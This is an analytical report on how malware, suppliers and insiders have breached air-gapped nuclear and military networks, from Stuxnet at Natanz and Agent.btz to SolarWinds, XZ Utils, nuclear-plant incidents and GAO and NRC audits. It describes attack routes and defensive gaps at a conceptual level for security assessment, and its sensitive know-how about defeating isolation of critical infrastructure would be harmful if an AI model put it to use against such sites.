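In early explanations of how Stuxnet reached Natanz, Albright and colleagues suggested that the attackers had infected the personal computers of staff, who then unknowingly brought the code in on removable drives. Symantec suggested that a contractor or another insider had brought it in, willingly or not, but labelled this scenario as speculation.

Each copy of the rotor version kept a record of the computers it had passed through. Symantec's analysts collected 3,280 copies and traced about 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones, which took place between June 2009 and May 2010 at five organisations that all had a presence in Iran. In one case, somebody had plugged the same USB stick into three computers. Another infection came only 12 hours after the attackers had compiled the code, which suggests that they had a quick route to that organisation.

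Langner argues that Stuxnet got into Natanz through contractors, who had weaker security than the plant, were not stopped by its guards, and had good reasons to connect their laptops to its most critical systems. He thinks contractors also brought it out, by taking their infected laptops to other customers. Some of these customers had remote connections to offices abroad, which let the program spread around the world. The code on the controllers could not spread to a computer, which contradicts the popular story that a programming error let Stuxnet escape from an infected controller.

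Dutch reporting later said that a spy played a central role in the attack. *How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran* (Zetter and Modderkolk, 2019) reports that the CIA and Israel's Mossad asked the Dutch intelligence service AIVD for help in 2004. The AIVD had recruited an Iranian engineer, who got into Natanz by posing as a mechanic for a front company and supplied information about the plant. The account is based on four intelligence sources, according to the Times of Israel's *Dutch mole planted infamous Stuxnet virus in Iran's nuclear program*. SC Media's *Dutch agency recruited Iranian mole to help U.S. and Israel plant Stuxnet* says the engineer either put the code into the plant's systems directly from a USB stick or infected the computer of somebody who worked there.

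In January 2024, Modderkolk published a different version in the newspaper de Volkskrant. According to the summary in Aksunger's *Dutch National Sabotaged Nuclear Facility in Iran* (2024), Dutch intelligence recruited the saboteur, a Dutchman named Erik van Sabben, in 2005. Van Sabben worked as an engineer in Dubai and installed equipment containing the malware at Natanz in 2007. Babel's *The failure of Iran's nuclear program in 2007* mentions a water pump and a USB drive as possible carriers, and adds that nobody knows whether van Sabben understood what the job involved. But Cyber Daily's *Dutch engineer revealed as Stuxnet agent* (2024) reports that neither van Sabben nor the AIVD, a Dutch intelligence service, knew the specifics of the operation. Other Dutch researchers doubt that the service acted on its own, as the title of Erasmus University Rotterdam's *The Stuxnet Operation* shows.

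Getting an agent's nationality wrong is a serious error, so the remaining details call for some caution. Delivery by water pump is hard to reconcile with the code. McDonald and colleagues found that the version that attacked valves spread only through Step 7 project files, so a pump could have delivered it only if the pump came with a computer or storage device holding such a file. IO+'s *Operation Stuxnet* reports the view of Wouter Scherpenisse, a doctoral researcher at Erasmus University, that the first variant required physical access to the plant. Somebody did have to carry a file in, but that person didn't have to be a spy. The same article connects van Sabben's work with the loss of nearly 1,000 centrifuges. The dates fit badly, because the version circulating in 2007 was the one that attacked valves, and the big losses came more than two years later.

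The two explanations are compatible if they apply to different versions. An agent may have brought in the valve version in 2007, and contractors may have carried the rotor version from 2009. Langner had inferred something like this from the code six years before the first Dutch report. He thought the later version spread aggressively because the attackers had lost their direct route into the plant.

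### What the attackers needed

Whichever route they used, the attackers needed several things that were much harder to get than malicious code:

- Intelligence on the plant. They knew how its valves and sensors were arranged and labelled and, if the usual account is right, which converters it used, which even the IAEA did not know. Langner joked that their source might also know "the favorite pizza toppings of the local head of engineering".
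- Test equipment. Symantec thought they needed a copy of the control system to try the code on. Langner argues that they also needed a working IR-1 cascade with real uranium gas in it, because empty centrifuges respond differently to changes in pressure and speed.
- A carrier. Somebody with access had to bring the code in, whether an agent or a contractor who knew nothing about it.
- Code that worked without contact. Every function needed for the sabotage was in the program from the start. Infected machines could pass updates to each other inside the isolated network, but somebody still had to carry the first updated copy in.
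- Skilled people and time. Symantec estimated five to ten core developers working for about six months, not counting testers and managers. Langner thinks that hiding the attack took well over half of the development cost.

Most of this list follows from the lack of feedback across an air gap, which also made the code fragile. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades, and according to Langner, that change alone would have made the valve attack useless.

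Working without contact also limited the attackers' control. After Iran blocked traffic to their servers in August 2010, they could no longer monitor or update the program remotely. Even before that, they could not switch off the code on controllers the program had already infected.

The zero-days were less important than their fame suggests. The valve version did not exploit any Windows flaw, and both versions manipulated the controllers mainly through ordinary features of the Siemens products, which no quick patch could remove. The main obstacles to attacking a secret, one-of-a-kind plant were gathering intelligence and testing the attack. Langner thought that only a state could have overcome them at Natanz, but that attackers with fewer resources could hit power stations and other facilities that use standard equipment. Experts disagree about how many of these obstacles AI could now overcome.

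### What Natanz can show about weapons systems

The lessons of Natanz apply most directly to factories that make nuclear material and weapon parts, because they also run machines with industrial controllers and need outside technicians to maintain them. Langner thinks nearly every industrial or military site with such controllers depends on contractors, many of whom are good engineers with poor computer security. After Stuxnet, it would be unreasonable to treat an air gap as sufficient protection for such a site.

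It is harder to draw conclusions from Stuxnet about missiles and submarines. Centrifuges at Natanz broke often, so a few more failures did not look suspicious, and the plant ran continuously, so the attackers could do damage gradually over months. Neither condition would help hide an attack on a missile in its silo. But a missile goes unused for years, so a fault that appears only at launch could go unnoticed until then. An attacker who wanted to disable missiles in a war would also need the code to act at the right moment without any outside signal, a problem Stuxnet's makers never had to solve.

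Stuxnet damaged machines by giving them bad instructions. It did not have to get past a coded lock or persuade two officers that an order was genuine, so it is not evidence that hackers could launch a nuclear weapon. The 21-second recording is the part of the attack most relevant to nuclear command, because it shows that operators can see a normal display while the equipment is failing. Cross-checking between sensors would make an early warning display harder to fake in this way.

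One case also can't show how often such attacks succeed. Other malware has crossed air gaps, but a failed attempt may leave no public trace, and the damage from a successful one may be mistaken for bad engineering. Stuxnet became famous because its later version spread to tens of thousands of computers that weren't its targets. Quieter programs may take much longer to find. *Researchers find malware that may have aimed to slow down Iran's nuclear* (Fountain, 2026) reports the recent discovery of one that altered calculations, probably also to hold back Iran's nuclear programme. Such sabotage would be especially worrying for weapons laboratories because they rely on simulations.

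## Other attacks through removable media, suppliers and insiders

Stuxnet, the best-documented attack on an isolated nuclear facility, is unusual because it broke equipment. Most other known attacks on isolated networks aimed to steal documents, and in several cases a common virus arrived by accident. None of the cases below gave an intruder control of a nuclear weapon or a reactor, but they show that code and data usually cross an air gap with help from someone doing a normal job.

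### Removable media

In October 2008, analysts at the US National Security Agency noticed a program trying to send signals to its maker from SIPRNet, the US military's network for secret material. *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (Nakashima, 2011) reconstructed the incident from interviews with two dozen current and former officials and others who knew of the operation. The program, known as Agent.btz, had circulated on the internet for months. It had also reached the separate network that carries top-secret intelligence, although neither network was supposed to have any connection to the internet.

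Accounts differ on how it got in. Lynn (2010), then deputy defence secretary, wrote in *Defending a New Domain* that a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on a flash drive, which someone then plugged into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. Officials who spoke to Nakashima thought someone in Afghanistan had probably used a drive in an internet cafe and then in a classified computer. Investigators collected thousands of drives but never identified the one that started the infection.

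Once inside, Agent.btz copied itself onto every drive plugged into an infected machine, but it needed instructions from a master computer about which files to steal. Officials told Nakashima that they had found no evidence that the code ever made contact or that secret documents reached an enemy. Lynn's description of a "digital beachhead", from which data could flow to foreign servers, therefore refers to what might have happened. The separation seems to have prevented the code's makers from using it, even though the code got in.

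Within a day of alerting senior officials, the agency's team had tested a way to make the program go dormant by answering its signals. Cleaning up took much longer because technicians had to take infected computers offline and reformat their disks. Brookings' *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* puts the whole effort at nearly 14 months. In November 2008 the Defense Department also banned thumb drives worldwide, which angered officers in the field who relied on them to download combat imagery and share reports. The department later lifted part of the ban. According to the Pentagon news report *Lynn: Cyberwarfare Extends Scope of Conflict*, Lynn admitted that until then "we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated".

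US officials suspected Russian intelligence, but Russia denied involvement. Some former officials doubted that Agent.btz was built to attack the US military and thought criminals might have written it. If they are right, the case is more worrying, because a program that wasn't designed to reach a top-secret network did so by luck.

Other attackers have built tools specifically for isolated networks. The Slovak security company ESET (2021) reviewed all the publicly known ones and counted 17 sets of tools, or "frameworks". All 17 attacked Windows computers, used USB drives to carry data across the gap, and served some form of espionage. ESET found no confirmed attack that used a covert channel such as heat, sound or radio emissions.

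The result about espionage depends partly on how ESET chose its cases. ESET counted only malware with a hidden way of passing information between the isolated machine and the attacker. A program that arrived on a USB stick and did damage without communicating with the attacker would not qualify. Stuxnet is on the list, and SecurityWeek reports ESET's point that Stuxnet collected information about Siemens project files as well as sabotaging equipment. The review is good evidence about how spies get data out of isolated networks, but it can't show that sabotage is rare.

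Most of the frameworks don't need an agent on site. The attacker infects an online office computer, often by email, and waits for somebody to plug in a USB stick. The malware copies itself onto the stick, and the user unknowingly carries it to the isolated machine. In a few cases ESET found no sign of an online computer and concluded that a collaborator on site had probably prepared the stick and collected the results.

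About half of the frameworks could only carry data out. Their makers had to decide in advance which files to look for and could not correct a mistake. The other frameworks could also carry commands in, which gave the attacker some of the feedback that an air gap normally removes. Most of these accepted only a few simple commands, such as copying files whose names matched a pattern.

A spying group called GoldenJackal used this kind of two-way exchange. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes its attack on a South Asian embassy in Belarus, which began in 2019 or earlier. It worked in three steps:

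1. A USB stick brought the first program to the isolated computer, where the user had to click on what looked like a folder. The program recorded details of the machine on the stick.
2. When the user next plugged the stick into an online computer, the details went to the attackers' server, which sent back further programs suited to that machine.
3. The stick carried these programs to the isolated computer, where they ran without another click.

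The attackers could therefore examine the machine before deciding what to send it, which Stuxnet's makers could not do at Natanz once their code was inside. But each exchange had to wait for the user to carry the stick back and forth, so a few rounds of trial and error could last weeks. Between May 2022 and March 2024 the same group attacked a government organisation in a European Union country with completely different tools. ESET thinks the group was very likely after confidential documents, and found it unusual for one group to build two such toolsets in five years.

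Attackers are still developing these tools. *APT37 combines cloud storage and USB implants to infiltrate air-gapped systems* (Paganini, 2026) describes a campaign by APT37, a group linked to North Korea. The security company Zscaler discovered the campaign in December 2025. The group has been active since at least 2012 and has attacked electronics, aerospace and other industries, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea's APT37 Expands Toolkit to Breach Air-Gapped Networks*.

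A recent case in the Japanese army involved a much simpler program. Newsweek's *Fake USB Sticks Spread China-Linked Virus in Japan's Army* (2026) summarises a report by the newspaper Nikkei based on internal army documents. In February 2025 a soldier at Itami, near Osaka, reported a slow computer, and a scan found a virus that had come from a USB stick. The army had acquired eight of these sticks during relief work after an earthquake in 2024, and six carried the virus. Staff had connected them to more than 50 computers, nearly half of which handled classified data such as unit movements.

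The army published its own findings in September 2026. According to *陸自、マルウェア感染USBは隊員の持ち込みと判明* (三村, 2026), an article on a Japanese security site, a member of staff had brought in the infected device against the rules. The headquarters then registered it as official equipment and used it from April 2024, including on systems separated from the internet. Staff didn't carry out the virus check that the rules required at every use. Investigators could not establish where the device had come from.

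The virus apparently did no harm. Japan's defence ministry described it as an old-fashioned type that only copies itself, and found no leak or spread to other systems. Nikkei linked the virus to a Chinese hacker group, which the ministry has not confirmed. But the sticks were in use for about ten months before anyone noticed the virus, and they noticed only because a computer ran slowly. A carefully written spying program would probably not have slowed the computer. The case also shows how an emergency can weaken a rule that people normally follow.

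An ordinary virus can sometimes do physical harm without anyone intending it. According to Reuters' *German nuclear plant infected with computer viruses, operator says* (2016), a technician at a US power company plugged an infected USB drive into the network of a turbine control system in 2013, and the plant stayed offline for three weeks. Reuters doesn't describe it as a nuclear plant, but nuclear plants also have turbines and visiting technicians.

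### Incidents at civil nuclear plants

The best-known incidents at nuclear power plants all began outside the systems that control the reactor. They differ in how far the malware got.

| Plant | How the malware arrived | What it reached | Reactor control and protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse, US (2003) | A consultant's data line that bypassed the firewall | Office network, then two monitoring systems on the plant network | Unaffected, according to the regulator |
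| Gundremmingen, Germany (2016) | Not established; 18 removable drives carried malware | Office drives and a computer system linked to fuel handling | Unaffected, according to the operator |
| Kudankulam, India (2019) | Through a network connected to the internet | Administrative network | Unaffected, according to the operator and the government |

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio was not air-gapped, because its network was linked to the owner's office network, which had a firewall to the outside. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2003) found that the firewall was set up to block Slammer, a worm that spread across the internet in January 2003. But a consultant who supplied software to the company had a data line into the office network that bypassed the firewall. Slammer infected the consultant's server and spread through this line to the office network, then to the plant network.

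The worm sent out so many copies of itself that the plant's computers could no longer communicate, but it did not steal or alter anything. Operators lost the safety parameter display, a screen that gathers the most important reactor readings, for 4 hours and 50 minutes, and the plant's process computer for 6 hours and 9 minutes. The NRC did not consider the event significant, because the control and protection functions kept working. According to a news report carried by the mailing list Information Security News, an analogue backup for the display was unaffected, and the reactor had been shut down since early 2002 for an unrelated fault.

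The NRC's judgement is reasonable for a reactor that wasn't running, but it would be harder to accept in an emergency. US regulators required safety displays after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where operators had misunderstood the state of the reactor. Losing those displays can make a plant less safe even if its controls are perfectly isolated, because operators can't see what is happening.

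Both mistakes behind the incident were organisational. Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw more than six months earlier, but the plant's computer engineers did not know about it. The NRC had also warned plants in February 2002 about outside connections that bypass their defences, but the company's IT staff handled the warning and never told the plant engineers. A manager relying on Davis-Besse's outdated network diagram could have wrongly believed that the firewall protected the plant.

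Isolation made more of a difference at Gundremmingen. Reuters reports that the plant's operator, RWE, found two common viruses, Ramnit and Conficker, on a computer system to which engineers had added software in 2008 for displaying data on the equipment that moves fuel rods. According to the BBC's *German nuclear plant hit by computer viruses*, staff discovered them while preparing to upgrade the control systems of a unit that was shut for maintenance. RWE had more than 1,000 computers checked and cleaned.

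Ramnit gives its makers remote control of a computer, and Conficker collects passwords and financial data. RWE said neither could update itself or steal data because the infected systems had no internet connection. This is plausible, since both programs need contact with their makers for most of what they do. But the viruses had reached a system related to nuclear fuel, and nobody seems to know how long they had been there. Mikko Hypponen of the security company F-Secure told Reuters that such infections were surprisingly common and generally not dangerous unless somebody had targeted the plant.

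Attackers may well have targeted Kudankulam, India's largest nuclear power plant. POWER's *Malware Discovered at Nuclear Plant in India* reports that security researchers identified malware found there as a version of Dtrack, a spying program from North Korea's Lazarus group. One researcher claimed that the intruders had reached a domain controller, a server that manages a network's accounts. A plant spokesman dismissed the reports as false on 29 October 2019. The next day, in a statement quoted by The Hindu, the operator confirmed the infection and disclosed that the national computer emergency team had spotted it on 4 September.

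The infected computer was on an administrative network connected to the internet. According to World Nuclear News' *Kudankulam cyberattack no threat to plant operations, minister confirms*, a minister told parliament that the reactor control system has no connection to that network or to any other external one. No public evidence contradicts this. The plant went further and called its critical systems "air-gapped and impossible to hack", according to Morgan Lewis' *India's Largest Nuclear Power Plant Endures Cyberattack* (2019), but Stuxnet had already infected air-gapped systems at Natanz. An administrative network may also hold contractors' names, equipment orders and maintenance dates, the sort of information Stuxnet's makers needed before they could attack.

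### Suppliers

Lynn warned in 2010 that tampering during manufacture was "perhaps the least understood cyberthreat", and disclosed that the Defense Department had found counterfeit hardware in systems it had bought. Counterfeit parts usually come from people seeking money rather than from spies, but if a fake chip can get through the purchasing process, a sabotaged one might too.

The largest known attack through a software supplier is SolarWinds. Intruders whom the US government identified as Russian intelligence officers broke into the company's systems and added hidden code to Orion, a program for managing networks. SolarWinds then signed updates containing the code and distributed them from March 2020. About 18,000 customers installed them, and the intruders exploited their access at around 100 companies and nine federal agencies. The attack became public only in December 2020, after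 the security company FireEye investigated a breach of its own systems.

The Department of Energy, one of the victims, reported the code only on its business networks. Isolation would have helped against this program, because it contacted the attackers over the internet for instructions and a copy on an isolated network would have received none. However, an isolated site that loaded the same update from a disc would have let the code in without suspicion, since the supplier's signature was genuine. If the code had contained all the instructions it needed for sabotage, as Stuxnet did, the lack of an internet connection would not have stopped it.

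The attackers behind the XZ Utils backdoor had to win trust instead of breaking in. XZ Utils is a free data compression program, maintained by volunteers and included in many versions of the Linux operating system. From 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to the project, while other accounts, probably run by the same people, pressed the overworked maintainer to share control. Jia Tan eventually gained the right to publish new versions, and in February 2024 released one with a hidden way into computers that accept remote logins.

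Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor in March 2024 because logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long. By then the altered versions had reached mainly test editions of Linux, so the harm was small. Part of the malicious code was in the packages that people download but not in the public source files that reviewers usually read. This was a simpler version of the problem Thompson described 40 years earlier, that clean source code doesn't guarantee a clean program. Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan.

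This backdoor also needed someone to connect from outside, so it would have been of little use against an air-gapped computer. The method is more worrying than the result, because it required no physical access and relied on over two years of patient, friendly and competent work under a false name. An AI system could in principle do that kind of work for many projects at once, although there is no evidence that one did so here.

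Israeli agents used suppliers to attack members of the armed group Hezbollah in Lebanon. They hid explosives in pagers and walkie-talkies and sold the devices through front companies. The pagers carried the brand of a real Taiwanese manufacturer. On 17 September 2024, thousands of the pagers exploded, and walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The two attacks killed dozens of people, including children, and injured about 3,000. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, later acknowledged approving the pager operation.

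Hezbollah had turned to pagers because it feared that Israel could track mobile phones. Some US officers have praised old computers in missile bases for a similar reason, that older and simpler technology is safer. Hezbollah's choice created an opening for anyone who could pose as a pager seller. The group reportedly put the pagers through airport scanners and found nothing.

The pager attack is only partly comparable to an attack on nuclear forces. The attackers set off the pagers with a radio message, which an air-gapped machine would not receive. Hezbollah also had to buy through intermediaries, while the established nuclear powers get most of their weapon components from domestic suppliers they can inspect. Smaller nuclear programmes that buy in secret are more exposed. Pakistan's and Iran's programmes both relied at times on smuggled equipment.

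A British case shows how a supplier can lose track of its contractors. The Telegraph reported in August 2024 that Rolls-Royce Submarines, which makes the reactors for Britain's nuclear submarines, had hired a firm to build a new intranet for its engineers. The firm gave part of the work to developers in Belarus and one in Siberia, although security-cleared staff in Britain were supposed to do it. Rolls-Royce denied that people without clearance could have reached sensitive information.

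The intranet is an internal website for staff and does not run on a submarine, and there is no public evidence that anybody inserted malicious code. Headlines about "submarine software" therefore made the risk sound worse than it was. The risk was indirect, because a hidden flaw in the site could have revealed who works on the reactors and how to contact them, which would help a foreign service recruit or deceive an insider.

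The most famous report of a hardware attack remains disputed. In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had added tiny spying chips to server circuit boards made for the US company Supermicro, and that the boards had reached nearly 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. All three companies denied it in detail, and the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the denials. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer article in 2021. Nobody has publicly produced an altered board. The report is therefore weak evidence that such an attack has taken place, though laboratory experiments have shown that altered chips can work.

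### Insiders

People with authorised access have taken large amounts of data out of closed networks, usually without technical skill. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied hundreds of thousands of documents from SIPRNet, including about 250,000 diplomatic cables, and gave them to WikiLeaks. Manning used rewritable discs at first, one of them labelled as music. The Pentagon had just spent more than a year clearing Agent.btz from the same network, and as Nakashima points out, the new defences did not prevent the leak. emptywheel's *Operation Buckshot Yankee and WikiLeaks* makes the same criticism of the thumb-drive ban, which left discs in use.

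Other leaks needed even less equipment:

- Edward Snowden, a contractor who administered systems for the National Security Agency, copied a large collection of its secret files in 2013. The agency was never certain how many.
- Jack Teixeira, a junior member of the US Air National Guard, posted secret and top-secret documents to an online chat group in 2022 and 2023. At first Teixeira typed out their contents and later photographed printed copies.
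- Jonathan Toebbe, a US Navy nuclear engineer, tried to sell design data on submarine reactors to a foreign country. Toebbe had carried the papers past security checkpoints a few pages at a time over several years, and was caught only because the supposed buyer was an FBI agent.
- Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear centre, took a camera to work in the 1980s and photographed the plant where Israel made material for its weapons. No computer was involved.

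Such cases continue. The Star's *Korean army soldier leaked materials related to Korea-US military exercises* (2026) reports that a South Korean sergeant had a four-year sentence upheld for selling classified documents to a Chinese intelligence organisation. Other losses come from carelessness. According to 서울신문's *퇴사자가 하드 뜯어가도 몰랐다… 우주·항공 기술 유출될 판* (2026), South Korean auditors found that an employee of a government research institute had taken out about 60,000 files from a restricted project and had not deleted them.

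Taking working control of an isolated system is much harder than copying documents from it. An insider who copies documents is using the computer for its normal purpose of letting authorised people read them. Each document is useful on its own, so the insider can stop at any time and still have something of value. Someone who wants control needs a way to load code that works on that particular machine and acts at the right moment, and an incomplete exploit is generally not useful.

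The insiders who did gain control already understood the equipment. In 1992 a programmer at the Ignalina nuclear plant in Lithuania put a virus into the plant's computer systems, reportedly to draw attention to their poor security. The plant suffered little harm. In 2000 Vitek Boden, who had helped to install a sewage control system in Queensland, Australia, used a laptop and radio equipment to send it false commands after the local council turned him down for a job. Hundreds of thousands of litres of sewage spilled into parks and rivers. Boden needed dozens of attempts over about two months, and an air gap would have blocked the radio access he used to make them.

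A leak can still help with a later attack on control systems if it includes reactor drawings or network diagrams. Most leakers have chosen documents of political or commercial interest, but a foreign intelligence service that runs an insider can ask for technical files instead.

### Why public cases are a biased sample

Isolation has often held or appeared to hold. At Kudankulam the intruders apparently got no further than the office network. At Gundremmingen the viruses had no way to contact their makers, and Agent.btz seems to have failed for the same reason. More recently, hackers broke into the US Air Force's cloud computing system, but according to Associated Press' *Hackers Got Into the Air Force Cloud Computing System* (2026), they did not affect any critical or classified systems. The investigation, which involves the White House's National Security Council among other bodies, may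 change that finding.

These successes are less certain than the failures, because a clean scan may only mean that the scanner didn't recognise the malware. Claims that nothing got in also tend to come from the organisation with the most to lose. For example, Kudankulam's spokesman denied an infection that the operator had known about for almost two months.

Several things keep skilled attacks out of the public record, sometimes for years. Security companies find much new malware through reports that their products send back from customers' computers, and ESET notes that isolated machines send none. SecurityWeek reports that the oldest known tool for crossing air gaps dates from 2005 but that researchers first described it publicly in 2014. Governments also delay disclosure. The Pentagon kept Agent.btz secret for nearly two years, and the Japanese army's infection became public 16 months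 after its discovery. OODA Loop (2003) reports that the NRC first acknowledged the Davis-Besse incident seven months after it happened, when a news site had already published the story.

The publicly known cases tend to involve code that spread widely, slowed computers down or kept trying to contact its makers. Quiet sabotage of a single site would do none of these things. Failed attempts are also missing from the public record, because a guard who confiscates a USB stick has no reason to publicize it and may never learn what was on it.

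These gaps can make the success rate look higher or lower than it is. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts on isolated networks and 10 succeed, a true rate of 1%. If half the successes become public but only one failure in a hundred does, outsiders will know of 5 successes and about 10 failures, and will conclude that a third of attempts succeed. If attackers instead hide nine successes out of ten while defenders publicise a third of the failures, outsiders will know of 1 success and 330 failures, which suggests a rate of only 0.3%. Nobody outside the intelligence services knows which case is closer to the truth, and even the services can count only the attacks they have found or carried out.

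## What audits found inside nuclear and military networks

Audits and inspections show ordinary practice better than attack cases do, because auditors also visit sites where nothing is known to have gone wrong. Some auditors read policies and interview managers, which can show that nobody is responsible for a barrier but not whether the barrier works. Others have testers try to break in.

### Links between office and control networks

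In May 2011 Sean McGurk, who ran the US Department of Homeland Security's centre for responding to cyberattacks, told Congress that in hundreds of assessments at private companies, government teams had never found the networks that run machinery fully separated from the office networks (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, *Cybersecurity*, hearing transcript, 2011). The two networks had 11 direct connections on average, and up to 250 in the most extreme cases. Some of the links were as ordinary as a shared printer. Companies had set them up to save time and money, McGurk told the news site FedScoop.

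These figures cover companies in many industries and don't describe nuclear plants. The companies had asked for help, in some cases after a break-in, so their security may have been worse than average. A direct connection can also have a firewall, but every connection needs its own protection, and the chance of a mistake grows with the number of connections. If each of 11 connections independently had a 95% chance of being properly secured (an invented figure), the chance that all 11 were secure would be only 57%.

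For *Cyber Security at Civil Nuclear Facilities* (2015), a report from the British think tank Chatham House, Baylon, Brunt and Livingstone interviewed 30 practitioners from several countries over 18 months. They concluded that the belief that all nuclear facilities are air-gapped is a myth. Some facilities had virtual private networks, which are encrypted connections over the internet. Operators did not always know about these connections, so they could honestly describe a plant as isolated and be wrong. The researchers did not inspect any plants, so they could not say how many had such connections or what the connections reached.

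### US rules for nuclear plants

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, introduced its main cybersecurity rule for power plants in 2009, six years after a worm disabled monitoring systems at Davis-Besse in Ohio. The rule covers computers used for safety, physical security and emergency response, as well as supporting equipment whose failure would affect them. Plants have to protect all of these against attacks up to a defined level, including attacks aided by an insider.

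The NRC's guidance describes a network with five levels, numbered 0 to 4, with the safety and security systems at level 4. Data may flow from level 4 down to level 3 and from there to level 2, but not back up. Plants normally enforce this with an air gap or a data diode. In a common design, the diode has a light source on the plant side and a light detector on the office side. Because the office side has no light source, no software can make the diode send a signal back.

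A data diode would probably have stopped the worm that came in from the office network at Davis-Besse. Unlike with a firewall, a mistake in the rules can't reverse the direction of the data. However, a diode protects only the cable it is attached to, so someone has to check that no other cable or modem bypasses it.

Diodes also make it harder to get legitimate updates in, so staff carry them in on portable devices, which the rules require plants to control. Staff generally have to use approved USB drives and laptops, scan them for malware before connecting them, and avoid moving them between security levels. Plants had to have both the one-way barriers and these controls in place by the end of 2012. NRC inspectors then checked the full programmes between 2017 and 2021.

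Security still depends heavily on maintenance staff and their suppliers. Scanners can miss new malware, and engineers sent to change a controller's program need permission to do so. If an engineer's laptop has been tampered with, a harmful change may look like the authorised one, as it did at Natanz. Plants try to reduce this risk with background checks, drug testing and supervisors trained to notice odd behaviour. These measures are aimed at people who mean harm or are unfit for work, and do much less to stop a trustworthy technician from unknowingly bringing in an infected file from a supplier.

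### The Sellafield prosecution

Britain has a rare case in which a court examined a nuclear site's cybersecurity. Sellafield, in north-west England, stores more radioactive waste than any other nuclear facility in the world, along with a large stock of plutonium. Its operator, Sellafield Ltd, pleaded guilty in June 2024 to three offences under the Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003. They are set out in ONR's *Sellafield Ltd fined £332,500 for cyber security shortfalls* (2024), from the Office for Nuclear Regulation, which brought the case:

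- Failing to protect sensitive nuclear information adequately on its IT network.
- Failing to arrange yearly checks of its IT systems by an authorised tester.
- Failing to arrange the same yearly checks for its operational technology.

The company had told the regulator that it was carrying out the yearly checks, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The judge attributed the failings partly to the industry's difficulty recruiting qualified staff.

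*UK Nuclear Waste Site Failed to Heed Warnings Over Cyber Risks* (2024), a Financial Times court report reposted by IENE, reports that independent testers requested by the regulator in late 2022 found weaknesses that could let hackers into Sellafield's network. Earlier that year, a subcontractor had emailed 4,000 documents from the company to a personal account, 13 of them marked "official sensitive", and no alarm was raised. Sellafield replied that most were the subcontractor's own files and that no sensitive information had been lost. NucNet, a nuclear news agency, reports that 75% of the company's servers were vulnerable.

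These findings do not show that an outsider could have caused a release of radiation. Sellafield's lawyer told the court that an intruder who took over the systems could not cause a catastrophe, and ONR found no evidence that anyone had exploited the weaknesses. The Guardian had reported that groups linked to Russia and China had hacked the site, which Sellafield and the government denied. ONR was more concerned about disruption. One of its inspectors estimated in 2023 that IT operations could take up to 18 months to recover from a successful ransomware attack, which could delay work on the site's most hazardous waste.

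The missed checks on operational technology are the most worrying finding for isolation. Those systems may have been adequately protected, but for at least a year the company lacked the independent evidence of this that it was supposed to have.

Sellafield has improved since then. In November 2025 the regulator moved it from the highest of three levels of attention to the middle one (ONR, 2025). The same announcement described a growing need in the nuclear sector to integrate IT with operational technology to improve results and reduce risk. British plants may therefore end up with more of the links that McGurk's teams kept finding, although planned links are easier to protect than forgotten ones.

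### Break-in tests of US weapons

The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, published *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* in 2013 after 18 months of briefings from officials and specialists. It reported that the military's own test teams usually defeated its systems with tools anyone could download. The board was not confident that critical US systems would work under attack by the most capable states, which can spend billions and plant flaws in equipment before it is delivered.

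The board treated nuclear forces as a special case. It noted that the military regularly evaluated their reliability, but that nobody had assessed most of the systems from end to end against an attack of this kind. Many later articles wrongly treated this lack of testing as proof that the systems were vulnerable. The board recommended protecting nuclear forces first, so that the United States could still retaliate if its conventional forces failed.

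The best public evidence from actual break-in tests is GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018). GAO, the congressional auditor, reviewed reports of tests that the military had run on selected weapons between 2012 and 2017, mostly while they were still in development. It also interviewed officials from nine weapons programmes. The testers routinely found flaws that could stop a weapon from doing its job, often using simple methods:

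- A team of two got into one system within an hour and had full control of it within a day, as AFCEA's *GAO: U.S. Weapon Systems Easily Hacked* recounts.
- Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, according to KPBS (2018). Several weapons used commercial or free software whose default passwords nobody had changed.
- One system kept out remote intruders but not "insiders and near-siders", meaning people with access to it or close by.

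The last result is the most relevant to air gaps, because the defence stopped remote attackers but not nearby ones. GAO warned of the familiar risk from USB devices and discs, and also that some weapons with no direct network connection were connected to other systems, such as electrical systems, that might be on the internet.

Officials in the weapons programmes believed their systems were secure and dismissed some of the test results as unrealistic. That objection was fair if a test gave the team access that a real attacker would struggle to get. But the tests were easier to withstand than a real attack in other ways because, as KPBS explains, testers could not freely attack contractors' systems or spend months or years on a target, as a foreign intelligence service can.

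GAO did not name the weapons, so readers can't tell whether any were nuclear. Chatham House's *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (Unal and Lewis, 2018) covers nuclear weapons, but it draws on published material and expert discussion rather than tests. Unal and Lewis judged attempted attacks on these systems fairly likely and increasingly so. They identified many points where an attack might start, including communications between command centres and missiles.

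### Audits of the warhead builders

GAO has examined NNSA, the US warhead agency, more directly. For its 2022 audit, it read documents and interviewed officials and contractors from all eight NNSA sites, but did not try to break into any systems. It checked for six basic practices: assigning responsibility for cyber risk, having a strategy for it, keeping policies up to date, assessing risks across the organisation, listing protections that several systems can share, and planning continuous monitoring. As of May 2022, NNSA's results differed sharply between its three kinds of computer system.

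| Kind of system | Examples | Practices fully in place |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IT | Computers for weapon design and simulation | 4 of 6 |
| Operational technology | Machines that make and test weapon parts, building controls | 0 of 6 |
| Nuclear weapons IT | Electronics inside a bomb or warhead | 1 of 6 |

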